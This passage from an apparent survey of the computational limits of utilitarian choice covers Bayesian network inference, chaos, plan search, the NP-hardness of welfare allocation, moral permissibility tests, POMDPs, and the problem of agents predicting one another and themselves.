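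*From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that more recent algorithms for approximating AIXI are still impractical, although they suggest that performance can improve steadily with more computing power and data.

### Finite models

A utilitarian can avoid universal priors by writing down a model with a limited number of variables. The usual tool is the Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each variable to those it directly influences. Each variable also has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it.

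Stenseke's example models a runaway trolley with eight yes-or-no variables, including whether it is a public holiday, whether it is raining, whether the operators are stressed and whether someone pulls a lever. A full table of their joint probabilities would need 255 independent numbers, but his network needs only 22, because most variables depend directly on only a few others.

If the arrows form a chain, prediction is easy. Suppose approving the road across the meadow brings funding with probability 0.9, and the town builds the road with probability 0.85 if it gets funding and 0.35 if it doesn't. The town then builds the road with probability 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.8. If a rare bird leaves with probability 0.9 when there is a road and 0.1 when there isn't, it leaves with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. At each step, the only earlier result we need is the previous variable's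 probabilities. Predicting a chain of n variables with v values each takes about nv² operations, or 400 for a hundred yes-or-no variables, even though those variables have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of values.

Exact inference is much harder in networks with unrestricted arrows. Stenseke reports Gregory Cooper's 1990 proof that it is NP-hard. To see why, we can build a logical formula into a network. Some variables are fair coin tosses, and others combine them with "and", "or" and "not", so that a final variable is true exactly if the tosses satisfy the formula. For the formula "(x or y) and (not x or z)", four of the eight combinations work, so the final variable is true with probability 1/2. In general, this probability is above 0 exactly if the formula has a solution, and finding out whether it has one is NP-hard. If a good outcome depends on the final variable being true, it is therefore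 NP-hard to determine whether an act has any chance of success.

Multiplying the probability by 2ⁿ gives the number of solutions. Exact inference therefore also counts solutions, which seems to be harder than finding one. Dan Roth showed in 1996 that exact inference is complete for #P, the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP.

Approximation sometimes helps. An agent that knows the present state can estimate the probability of an outcome by simulating the network 10,000 times with random numbers and counting how often the outcome occurs. The typical error is at most half a percentage point, however many variables there are.

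The difficulty returns when the agent has to reason from evidence. Suppose we toss some extra coins, ten more than the formula has variables, and then learn that either the formula is true or all the extra coins came up heads. If the formula has no solution, the probability that it is true is 0. If it has at least one, the probability is above 0.999. An estimate within 0.49 of the correct probability would be enough to determine whether the formula has a solution, so even a rough approximation is NP-hard. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved a result of this kind in 1993. Simulation doesn't help because almost no run would match the evidence.

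Dagum and Luby later found a fast approximation for networks without extreme conditional probabilities. This excludes the puzzle, whose logical connections have probabilities of 0 and 1. Exact inference is also fast if the network has low treewidth, which measures how far its connections depart from a tree. For n variables with v possible values each and a treewidth of w, standard methods take about n × v^(w+1) operations. A hundred yes-or-no variables therefore take about 200,000 operations if w is 10, and about 2 × 10¹⁷ if w is 50. A 50-by-50 grid whose cells depend on their neighbours has a treewidth of at least 50, so the computation needed for exact inference in models of physical space grows quickly with their size.

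Stenseke warns that a network simple enough for fast inference may not represent the real causes. The town's chain has no arrow from the council's vote to the bird, but the vote might lead someone to drain the meadow before any funding arrives. A fast, exact calculation on the chain would then give the wrong answer. The model also covers only one decision. Further difficulties arise when the agent must choose a whole plan in which each act affects what it will later observe, or when other agents are trying to predict what it will do.

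### Chaos

A perfect model can still give poor forecasts if the agent can't measure the present exactly. In a chaotic system, small errors grow roughly exponentially. An initial error of δ₀ becomes about δ₀ × e^(λt) after time t, where λ is the rate of growth, until it is as large as the system allows. If we can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast is useful for a time of

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀)

Much more precise measurements add relatively little time to a forecast, because its length grows with the logarithm of the precision. Suppose errors double every two days, we measure a temperature to within 0.001 degrees, and we can tolerate an error of 1 degree. The forecast lasts about 20 days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends it to about 40 days, and another thousandfold improvement extends it to about 60.

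An even simpler example is to repeatedly double a number between 0 and 1, dropping any whole part each time. In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point and moves the others one place to the left. Someone who knows only the first ten binary digits of the starting number can tell whether each of the first ten states is above or below 1/2, but has no information about later states.

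A lecture from Complexity Explorer emphasises that chaos differs from undecidability, which remains even when we know the starting state exactly. With an exact starting number, each step of the doubling rule is easy to calculate. But an agent that has to measure the starting number would need one more digit for every further step it predicts.

Statistical forecasts may still be possible, and the choice formula uses forecasts of this kind. Under the doubling rule, for almost every starting number, the sequence is above 1/2 half the time in the long run. Suppose a person has a welfare of 1 whenever the number is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise, and a policy would lower this threshold to 1/4. The policy raises her long-run average welfare from 1/2 to 3/4, and we can calculate this without predicting each step. Similarly, one can often estimate how a change will affect a region's climate without forecasting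 the weather on any given day.

This works because the unknown digits make the possible states spread out in a stable pattern. Some systems have several such patterns, and a small difference in the starting state may determine which one they follow. Others may have statistics that no general method can compute. *Characterisation of sets of limit measures after iteration of a cellular automaton* (2013) proves an undecidability result for the long-run statistics of cellular automata that start in a random state.

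Statistical forecasts are also of little use for predicting the effects of acts that only disturb the starting state. If someone changes the starting number from 0.3 to 0.3001, the long-run average will almost certainly stay at 1/2, but the states at particular steps will soon differ completely. Whether a utilitarian may ignore such unforeseeable effects is both a moral and a statistical question.

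Where a stable pattern exists but nobody can calculate it directly, forecasters can run a simulation many times from slightly different starting states. This estimates common outcomes well but rare ones poorly. Ten thousand runs have a 99 per cent chance of missing a disaster with a probability of one in a million. Yet if that disaster would be ten million times as bad as an ordinary loss, it contributes more to the expected value than a certain ordinary loss.

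## Searching for the best plan

Stenseke separates the difficulty of choosing from the difficulty of predicting by using an oracle that immediately returns the total welfare that any course of action would produce. An agent with this oracle would still have to decide which courses of action to ask about, and there may be too many to ask about them all.

### From single acts to plans

Choosing one act from a list of n takes n questions to the oracle. If the oracle reports each person's utility separately, the agent needs n questions per person. For twenty acts and a million people, that is 20 million questions, which a computer can process in moments, so a large population doesn't make this choice hard.

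But agents can usually do more than one thing, and one act can change the effect of another. A town that moves the newts and then drains the pond gets a different result from a town that drains the pond first. Stenseke therefore uses the oracle to value whole plans, in which no act appears more than once. With n available acts, there are n(n + 1)/2 plans of one or two acts when order makes no difference and n² when it does. If plans can have any number of acts, there are 2ⁿ − 1 when order makes no difference and about 2.72 × n! when it does, where n! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n.

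| Available acts | One act | One or two acts | One or two, in order | Any set | Any ordered plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 100 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 400 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

With four acts, the agent can easily check every plan. With twenty acts and a billion questions per second, checking every set takes about a millisecond, but checking every ordered plan takes about 210 years. If the agent can repeat acts, it has even more plans to check, about 10²⁶ for twenty steps. Stenseke's version also assumes that the world doesn't change while the agent calculates.

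### Hidden values and known formulas

A large number of plans can cause two different difficulties.

If the values are arbitrary and the agent can learn them only from the oracle, it may need to ask too many questions to find the best plan. Suppose a town is considering thirty measures, which can be combined into about a billion sets, and exactly one set is worth 1 while every other set is worth 0. An agent that asks about a million sets has about a one in a thousand chance of finding the good one.

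An agent may be unable to work out the best plan even if it knows a short formula for the value of every plan. Suppose that in a second town each measure has its own value, and each pair of measures has a bonus or penalty if the town adopts both. For thirty measures, 465 numbers then determine the value of every set, so the agent needs no oracle. But finding the best set is NP-hard for formulas of this type, so probably no method is fast for every list of numbers. If P equaled NP, a fast method would exist for the second town, but in the first town the agent might still need to ask the oracle about a billion questions.

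Stenseke calls the problem of finding the best salad NP-hard, because it is a version of choosing numbers that add up to an exact total. That description fits if a formula gives the values. If the values are arbitrary, the number of questions is a stronger obstacle, because it doesn't depend on the unproved belief that P and NP differ. If all 2ⁿ − 1 values are already in a table, finding the largest takes time proportional to the table's length, so the problem counts as tractable, although the table may be too long to store.

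Some short formulas allow a fast search. Suppose the measures form a row, and each interacts only with its neighbours. The agent can go along the row and keep two numbers, the best total that includes the latest measure and the best total that leaves it out. For a hundred measures, this takes a few hundred additions, although there are about 10³⁰ possible sets. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) makes a similar point about plans that unfold over time. Simulating a single plan takes effort proportional to the number of steps multiplied by the number of individuals and interactions in the model. Comparing plans may require exponentially many simulations in the worst case, but if interactions are local enough, the number can stay polynomial in the number of steps.

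### Dividing goods

Utilitarians often have to divide a fixed stock of goods among people to maximize total utility. Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem in detail because it also arises in auctions. There are nᵐ ways to divide m indivisible items among n people, so ten items can be divided among three people in 59,049 ways.

*Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* (Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan, 2002) proves that finding the best division of goods is NP-hard even with two people whose utilities are known. To see how the proof works, suppose a charity is dividing food parcels weighing 3, 5, 6 and 11 kilos between two families. The first family gains 1 unit of utility per kilo. The second gains 2 per kilo, but only for the first 16 kilos, because it can't store more. If the second family gets s kilos, the total utility is (25 − s) + 2s = 25 + s when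 s is at most 16, and (25 − s) + 32 = 57 − s when s is greater. The total can therefore reach 41 only if some of the parcels weigh exactly 16 kilos together, as the 5 and 11 kilo parcels do. A method that found the best division for every list of parcels would also determine whether any given list of numbers contains a selection with a given total, and that problem is NP-hard.

The problem is often easier than this example makes it look. If all weights are in whole kilos, the charity can go through the parcels one by one and keep a list of the totals it can make so far. With a hundred parcels and a storage limit of 1,000 kilos, this takes at most about 100,000 steps. Two-person cases of this type are hard only when the numbers have many digits.

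Feige and Vondrák (2010), in *The Submodular Welfare Problem with Demand Queries*, prove a result that avoids this weakness. In their version, there are many people and each cares about only a few items, so a short table fully specifies each person's utility. It is still NP-hard to guarantee a total utility above a certain fraction of the maximum. Rounding the numbers wouldn't help, because the result already allows for small errors.

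### Guarantees from diminishing returns

Both results hold even if everyone's utility has diminishing returns, meaning that an item never adds more to a larger collection than to a smaller one. More exactly, if S is part of T and x is in neither, then

u(S with x) − u(S) ≥ u(T with x) − u(T)

Computer scientists call a function submodular if having more items never increases the value of adding another. For example, a second coat is usually worth less than the first. A left shoe violates this condition because it is worth more to someone who already has the right one.

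Diminishing returns make it easy to find a fairly good division, but not the best one. Lehmann and colleagues take the items in any order and give each one to the person whose utility it increases most at that point. This requires at most two questions per person for each item, and the total utility is always at least half of the greatest possible total.

To see why, suppose the method gives an item to Clara, who gains p from it, when the best division would have given it to David. David loses at most p, because the method gives each item to whoever gains most from it. Clara may now get less from the items she would have received in the best division, but this loss is also at most p. Each gain of p therefore reduces what could still be achieved with the remaining items by at most 2p. Adding this up over all the items shows that the best total is at most twice the method's total.

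The method can do this badly. Suppose Clara can sleep in either bunk of a bunk bed, but David can't climb to the upper one. A bed is worth 1 to either of them, and a second bed is worth nothing. If the method assigns the lower bunk first, the two tie for it, and if Clara gets it, the upper bunk is useless to both. The total is then 1, while giving Clara the upper bunk and David the lower would total 2. Assigning the upper bunk first would avoid the mistake, but the guarantee has to hold for every order.

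Jan Vondrák later found a method that guarantees 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the best total, on average over its random choices. It first hands out fractions of the items in many small steps. With N steps, each closes about 1/N of the remaining gap to the best total, so the gap left at the end is about (1 − 1/N)ᴺ of its original size. This approaches 1/e, or about 37 per cent, as N increases. The method then converts the fractions into whole items randomly, in a way that preserves the expected total.

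A method that learns utilities only by asking what particular sets are worth must ask exponentially many questions to guarantee more than this however many people there are. Mirrokni, Schapira and Vondrák (2007) prove in *Tight Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Welfare Maximization in Combinatorial Auctions* that this holds even for agents with unlimited computing power. For two people, the limit is 75 per cent.

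Suppose somebody has secretly split a large stock of items into two halves, and a set contains a share x₁ of the first half and x₂ of the second. Both people have the same utility function, which is one of these:

f = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)

g = 1 − (1 − (x₁ + x₂)/2)²

Under f, each person can get a utility of 1 by receiving one complete half, for a total of 2. Under g, a person's utility depends only on the size of their share, and the best total is 3/4 + 3/4 = 1.5. If a set contains equal amounts of both halves, f and g give it the same value. The agent doesn't know the secret split, so almost every large set it asks about contains nearly equal amounts of both halves. Mirrokni and colleagues adjust the functions slightly so that they give exactly the same value to every such nearly balanced set. The agent can't tell whether the best total is 2 or 1.5 without asking an enormous number of questions,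 so with fewer questions it can't guarantee much more than three quarters of the best total.

Asking people which set of items they would choose if each item had a given price provides more information and raises the limit a little. With such questions, Feige and Vondrák can guarantee slightly more than 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent), though the improvement they prove is only about one part in a trillion, or one in 100,000 with a more technical argument. They value the result because it shows that 63 per cent isn't a natural limit for every kind of question. But even someone who knows her own preferences may find these questions hard to answer, since choosing the best set at given prices can be NP-hard.

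### What the guarantees require

For a utilitarian, the 63 per cent figure depends on several conditions. Somebody must have put the utilities on a common scale, and the answers about them must be accurate. Extra items must never make anyone worse off, which rules out a gift that takes up space the family needs. Each person's utility must depend only on what that person receives. A parent who cares whether her children eat doesn't fit the model, unless we treat the whole family as one recipient.

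The guarantee is also a percentage of the gain over giving people nothing. Suppose each of two people has a welfare of −10 with no goods, and the best division raises their combined welfare from −20 to 0. A method that secures 63 per cent of that gain brings their combined welfare to −7.4. This result can't be meaningfully expressed as a percentage of the best total, because the best total is 0.

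Weaker conditions give much weaker guarantees. One such condition is that two sets together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values, which still allows an item to add more to a larger collection than to a smaller one. Mirrokni and colleagues show that, under this condition, a method that asks a reasonable number of questions about values can guarantee only about 1/√m of the best total for m items, ignoring constant factors. For a hundred items, that is around 10 per cent. If sets are always worth at least as much together as apart, like left and right shoes, the guaranteed fraction shrinks almost as fast as 1/m. Many public projects have this feature because their parts are worth little until the whole is finished, as with a bridge.

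A stronger condition makes an exact solution possible. Items are gross substitutes if raising the price of one never reduces anyone's demand for another. In a method by Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford, all prices start at 0 and people say which items they want. The price of every item that more than one person wants is then raised slightly, and this is repeated until no two people want the same item. Small enough price rises make the resulting division as close to the best as one likes, and other methods find the best division exactly in polynomial time. The prices can be amounts of utility on the common scale, used only in the calculation, rather than money that anyone pays. However, Lehmann and colleagues show that the utility functions for which items are gross substitutes are a vanishingly small part of those with diminishing returns, so a utilitarian would need a special reason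 to expect them.

### Testing whether a plan is permissible

An agent might be given a plan and asked whether it is morally acceptable, rather than asked to find the best one. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, by Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, studies how hard this is under six moral principles. Its model of the world has a finite number of variables, each with a finite number of possible values. An act has a precondition and some effects, and other events happen at fixed times. Every act and every fact has a number for how good or bad it is. The utility of a plan is the sum of the numbers for all facts that hold at the end, so a pain that has passed counts only if the final state includes a record of it.

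Two well-known cases illustrate the principles. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever, diverting it onto a track where it will kill one. In the second, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. In both models, acting has a utility of 5 − 1 = 4, and doing nothing has a utility of 1 − 5 = −4. Pushing the man counts as bad in itself, while pulling the lever counts as neutral.

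| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Lever | Push | Difficulty of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | it contains no act that is bad in itself | Yes | No | Linear |
| Utilitarian | no reachable final state has greater utility | Yes | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | leaving out some of its acts would not prevent any harm that results | No | No | co-NP-complete |
| Asimovian | no other plan would prevent any harm that results | No | No | PSPACE-complete |
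| Do no instrumental harm | no harm that results is a means to one of its goals | Yes | No | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | it passes the first and fifth tests, has a good goal and no bad one, and ends with positive utility | Yes | No | co-NP-complete |

The Asimovian principle, named after the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, forbids every plan in both cases, including doing nothing, because some harm is avoidable whatever the agent does.

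The deontological test is fast because the input already assigns each act a moral value, so it only has to check that no act in the plan has a negative value.

The do-no-harm test takes longer because several acts may each be enough to cause the same harm. If a plan poisons a well twice, leaving out only one of the poisonings saves nobody. The test must therefore consider every combination of acts that the agent could leave out, and a plan with forty acts has about a trillion such combinations. This test belongs to co-NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which one can quickly check a proof that the answer is "no". Here the proof is a shorter version of the plan that avoids the harm. One can check it by simulating the shorter plan, but finding it may be hard.

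The utilitarian test requires comparing the plan with everything else the agent could do, and a better plan may be extremely long. For example, fifty yes-or-no variables have about 10¹⁵ possible states. If the available acts can change them only as a binary counter does, getting from all zeros to all ones requires passing through every state. Such a plan would be impractical to write down as evidence, but simulating it requires storing only the current state. A standard result shows that a program can search for such a plan with a polynomial amount of memory, so the problem belongs to PSPACE.

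Lindner and colleagues show that the utilitarian test is among the hardest problems in PSPACE by turning an arbitrary planning puzzle into a moral question. In their construction, a robot can press a button that helps one person. It can also press a second button that helps another person, but only after it has solved the puzzle. Pressing only the first button has a utility of 1, while pressing both has a utility of 2. The plan of pressing only the first button is therefore permissible exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Deciding whether such puzzles have a solution is PSPACE-complete, so the utilitarian test is too.

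The difference between utilitarianism and harm avoidance depends partly on these very long plans. If we limit all plans to a polynomial number of steps, which seems reasonable for agents with limited lifetimes, any better plan is short enough to write down and check. The utilitarian test is then in co-NP, like the test for avoidable harm, though it may still be intractable.

Rules also save less computation when the agent has to find a plan rather than just test one. If no available act is bad in itself, every plan passes the deontological test, and finding one that achieves a given goal is the ordinary planning problem, which is PSPACE-complete. A deontologist can often avoid this problem by doing nothing, provided that no duty requires a particular result, but a utilitarian has to compare doing nothing with the other available plans.

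### Acting on incomplete observations

Lindner's agents know the state of the world at every step. This makes planning easy when there are few states, even if events are random. With 1,000 states, ten acts and twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences of acts, but the agent can work backwards instead of checking each one. It finds the best act for each state at the last step, then uses those results for the step before, and so on. This takes 1,000 × 10 × 20 = 200,000 evaluations, each an average over at most 1,000 possible next states. The method works because the best way to continue depends only on the current state and the number of steps left.

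However, utilitarians rarely know the whole state, if only because they can't observe other people's welfare directly. Their problem is closer to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent has to choose acts partly for the information they provide.

A doctor's patient has one of two equally likely diseases. The right treatment is worth 10 and the wrong one −10. Each test reduces the total value by 1 and gives the correct result 90 per cent of the time. Treating the patient immediately has an expected value of 0. Testing once and then treating is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 7. If at most two tests are possible, the second is not worth ordering. When it agrees with the first, it doesn't change the treatment, and when it disagrees, the two diseases are equally likely again. Always testing twice is therefore worth only 6. But if the doctor can order a third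 test whenever the first two disagree, the plan is worth about 7.3. Whether she should order the second test therefore depends on whether a third will be available, and she has to compare whole plans to decide.

Such a plan must specify an act for every possible sequence of observations. With two acts and two possible observations at each step, a five-step plan must cover 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 situations, so there are 2³¹, or about two billion, possible plans. A ten-step plan must cover 1,023 situations, and there are about 10³⁰⁸ such plans.

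Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether any plan for a POMDP reaches a given expected value, if the horizon is no longer than the number of states. The complete plan may be too long to store, but a program can examine one sequence of observations after another and reuse its memory. The result applies even though the input specifies every probability and value, so the agent knows how its world works but not which state it is in.

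With no limit on the horizon, the problem becomes undecidable. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon (2003) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some plan has a probability of success above a given threshold. The undecidable predictions discussed earlier required something infinite in the world, such as an endless row of cells. Here there are finitely many states, acts and observations, but an unlimited sequence of observations can lead the agent to infinitely many different beliefs, because its beliefs are probabilities.

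Madani and colleagues also proved that when rewards are discounted, no algorithm can always decide whether a plan exceeds an exact threshold. As with prediction, allowing a margin of error makes the problem finite and therefore decidable, but it may still be intractable. These results describe the worst case, and planners that simulate a random sample of possible futures often find good plans for particular POMDPs.

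### Comparing the cost of moral theories

An earlier paper, *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (Reynolds, 2005), found that consequentialism and deontology fall into equivalent complexity classes, so utilitarian choice may not always require more computation than following rules. For each of these strategies and for hedonism, the paper defined a condition that an act must satisfy and measured the time needed to check it. Hedonism was the least complex. According to Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Reynolds found that consequentialism and deontology take exponential time in the worst case. They say this conflicts with the finding that deontological plans can be checked in linear time.

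The two analyses need not contradict each other, because "deontology" covers more than one computational problem. Lindner and colleagues assume that somebody has already labelled each act as good, bad or neutral. If an agent must work out for itself whether a statement will mislead its listener, it has to predict what the listener will believe, and that prediction adds to the computation needed to follow the rule. Utilitarian choice likewise looks easy if somebody has already calculated the value of every plan. Any comparison between the theories therefore depends on how much has already been computed and supplied as input.

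Stenseke and Balkenius also ran an experiment. They built simulated environments with ten situations, each offering a set of possible acts. Every act had a fixed value between −40 and +40, chosen at random, which the agent could discover only by performing the act. They tested three algorithms over 300 decisions and counted the steps each one took:

- ConsExplore tries every act in a situation, then compares all the stored values each time the situation returns and performs the best act.
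- ConsExploit performs the first act it knows to have a positive value, and tries new acts only until it finds one.
- ConsExploreDeo explores like the first algorithm, but then saves the best act as a rule, such as "in situation 4, do act 7", and follows the rule from then on.

All three had nearly reached their long-run performance after about 100 decisions. ConsExplore and ConsExploreDeo both ended up with the best acts, but ConsExploreDeo used only a twentieth of the resources. ConsExploit was also much faster than ConsExplore, but chose acts that were only good enough. If each situation had ten acts, the best would be worth about 33 on average, while the first positive one would be worth about 20.

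The factor of twenty is less informative than it seems, because the saving comes from storing results, which a consequentialist can do too. The values never change, so ConsExplore keeps repeating a comparison whose result it could have stored. Stenseke and Balkenius themselves describe the hybrid as a form of rule consequentialism. If the values changed over time, the hybrid's saved rules could become harmful, and it has no way to detect this. It also has to perform every act once, including acts worth −40, before it can form a rule.

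Each situation in this experiment also requires only the easy choice of one act from a list, so the results don't show how the amount of computation grows when acts combine into plans. Stenseke and Balkenius note that in a real machine, such as a self-driving car, the moral choice might require an insignificant amount of computation compared with training and sensing.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) comes closer to the problem of searching for a plan. It tested a planner that can apply several moral theories at once, such as concern for each of two people and an absolute ban on stealing. Running time tended to increase with the number of moral considerations, though absolute rules were easy to process, much as in Lindner's analysis. When the planner had to consider both people and minimise an ordinary cost, it examined 271 of the 286 combinations of state and time in its scenario,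 or 95 per cent. Examining nearly every combination is feasible when there are only 286, but each additional yes-or-no variable can double their number.

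## Predicting other agents and oneself

A planner can treat the weather as a mechanism because a forecast of rain does not affect the rain. But people may behave differently after they hear a forecast about themselves or work out what the forecaster expects. If a world model contains such people, the correct prediction can depend on which prediction the planner makes. Stenseke counts these strategic dynamics among the sources of complexity in ethical problems.

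### Someone resolved to do the opposite

Suppose Clara announces every morning whether David will drink tea or coffee, and David always drinks the other one. Her announcement can't be right, however much she knows about him. This is a diagonal argument, and Turing's proof about the halting problem has the same form.

This argument alone doesn't invalidate the choice formula. The formula uses the probability of each history given each act, and Clara's announcement is one of her acts. She knows exactly what will follow either announcement, so if tea would be better for David, she should announce coffee. Her world model is perfect even though she can't make a true forecast in public.

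The problem is more serious if David can find out Clara's prediction without hearing it. Suppose she predicts with a program that always finishes, and David has a copy. He can run it on a description of himself and do the opposite of whatever it predicts, so keeping her prediction secret doesn't help. So no program can correctly predict every agent that can run programs. But David needs enough computing power to finish the calculation before breakfast. If Clara has far more than he does, his copy will still be running when he has to choose, and she can predict what he does then. Two agents can't both predict each other this way, because each would need more computing power than the other.

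### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Published polls may lead some voters to join the majority and others to support the weaker side. Herbert Simon showed in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* (1954) that a correct public forecast can exist anyway. Let p be the published forecast of a candidate's vote share, and f(p) the share that results once people have read the forecast. The forecast is correct if f(p) = p. Both shares lie between 0 and 1, so f(p) can't be below p when p is 0 or above p when p is 1. If f is continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast never cause jumps in the vote, then f(p) must equal p for at least one value of p. This is the simplest case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

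Suppose a town votes on a road, and a pollster publishes a forecast p of the share who will vote for it. The actual share is f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5 × (p − 0.5), because some voters turn against whichever side seems to be winning. A forecast of 60 per cent will be wrong, since the road will then get 55 per cent, but a forecast of 56.7 per cent will be correct.

The theorem doesn't apply to David because his reaction to the forecast jumps from one drink to the other. If Clara announces a probability of tea, he drinks tea whenever it is below 1/2 and coffee whenever it is above. She can be right only if she announces exactly 1/2 and he then tosses a coin. An electorate's reaction also jumps, because votes come in whole numbers. But if few people change their minds at the same point, the jumps are small and some forecast will be nearly right.

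Simon showed that a correct forecast exists, but the pollster can't find it without knowing how people will react. There may also be several correct forecasts. If depositors read that few people will withdraw their money from a bank, few do, and if they read that most people will, most do. Either forecast would come true if published, but the bank would survive only the first. Since both are accurate, a utilitarian would have to choose between them by comparing the consequences of publishing each.

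### Rational players who cannot learn to predict each other

Agents often have to predict one another from past behaviour alone. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players who repeat a game forever will learn to predict one another if they choose optimally given their beliefs, revise those beliefs by Bayes' theorem, and start with priors that contain a "grain of truth". A player's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategies that the others actually use.

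John Nachbar argued in 1997 that this condition is very hard to meet for players who revise their beliefs by Bayes' theorem. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they don't. Suppose each player believes that the other is tossing a coin with an unknown but fixed bias. As the evidence comes in, each almost always finds that one side has the higher expected value and shows that side for certain. Neither is tossing a coin, so each player's prior excluded the opponent's real strategy. Nachbar argued that in games like this, it is difficult to find any plausible family of beliefs that includes the best replies of the players who hold them.

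Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, proved that rational agents' behavior can be impossible to predict by any method of learning from observed actions, Bayesian or not. In their version of matching pennies, the prizes are an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke and a bag of chips, and neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

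Suppose that after ten rounds, player A predicts that B will show tails, and so decides to show tails herself. If B is a good predictor too, she expects this and shows heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them randomises. But a strictly rational player randomises only if both options have exactly the same expected utility. Ten rounds can go in about a million ways, so B's beliefs allow at most about a million forecasts for the next round. If B's utilities were drawn at random from a continuous range, there is no chance that any of these forecasts makes her options exactly equal.

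This simple argument applies to players who care only about the current round. The full theorem also covers players who plan ahead, and Foster and Young prove it under the following assumptions:

- two players repeat a game in which one's gain is almost exactly the other's loss, and every equilibrium of the underlying game requires both to mix all their actions;
- small random amounts, drawn once before play begins, alter the payoffs, and each player sees only her own;
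- both players are perfectly rational and discount the future.

If the random amounts are small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other. Play also does not come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. A player who makes occasional mistakes still counts as learning to predict, as long as the average squared error of the player's forecasts falls to zero.

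A food inspector who must guess which of two kitchens a dishonest owner will use faces much the same problem as these players. A utilitarian who only wants to know how many people will fall ill may have an easier task, since an observer may still find regularities in average behaviour, as Foster and Young note. For example, if both players in ordinary matching pennies respond to each other's past frequencies, the long-run frequencies approach those of the equilibrium. The proof also relies on exact rationality. If players were a little less sensitive and showed each side about half the time whenever the options were almost equally good, they could randomise without exact equality.

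### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

A Bayesian agent usually needs more computing power than whatever it predicts, which is a problem when two equally powerful agents must predict each other. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example where the problem doesn't arise. Two agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed step, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to this belief is a strategy of the same kind, so both priors contain a grain of truth. Adding "copy the other player's last move" to the possible strategies destroys this property, because the best reply is then no longer among them.

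Their general solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device introduced in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). An agent can ask it whether a given program will output 1 with a probability greater than p. The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

This last rule deals with people like David. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite. Either definite answer would be wrong, because the program would output 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. But the oracle can answer by tossing a fair coin. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the only case where the oracle is allowed to answer at random. As in Simon's reply, a consistent forecast exists because the forecast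 can take an intermediate value.

With a reflective oracle, Leike and colleagues define a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the best replies of Bayesian agents whose priors cover the whole class. Agents that know the game and one another's strategies can all choose best replies at once, even though each agent's strategy is defined in terms of the others'. Agents that don't know what game they are playing may do badly. In matching pennies, one might repeat "heads, heads, tails" forever while the other always shows heads, because each has a dogmatic prior that makes it expect a reward of 0 forever if it changes strategy. Agents that use Thompson sampling explore more, and Leike and colleagues prove that these agents almost reach an equilibrium in the long run.

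This doesn't contradict the theorem about ice cream and milk shakes. Only countably many programs exist, so if someone draws payoffs from a continuous range, the probability that any program with a reflective oracle could compute them is 0. Agents that use Thompson sampling also aren't perfectly rational in the strict sense, because they act on a randomly chosen hypothesis.

No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle, but one such oracle is limit computable, like the value of AIXI's choices on the revised definition. A program can build a table of the oracle's answers, backtracking whenever it finds a contradiction, until each answer settles. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for two players with a known table of payoffs. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, and specialists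 believe that the hardest of them, the PPAD-complete ones, are intractable. A correlated equilibrium, however, can be found in polynomial time. In this kind of equilibrium, a mediator privately recommends an act to each player, and nobody gains by disobeying.

### Predicting oneself

An agent that models the whole world also has to model itself. Suppose a computer could always work out by half past twelve whether a lamp would be on at one o'clock. Someone could connect the lamp to the computer so that its state at one was the opposite of the prediction, making the prediction wrong. This is why no computer can in general simulate the world that contains it faster than that world runs. If the prediction arrived only after one o'clock, the lamp could not react to it and there would be no contradiction.

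Memory also limits prediction. A world of 100 two-state cells has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, but a computer made of 40 of those cells has 2⁴⁰, so it can't store a complete description of an arbitrary state of the world. Neither limit rules out predicting particular things. Astronomers can calculate eclipses centuries in advance because the orbits are regular and the moon doesn't respond to the calculation.

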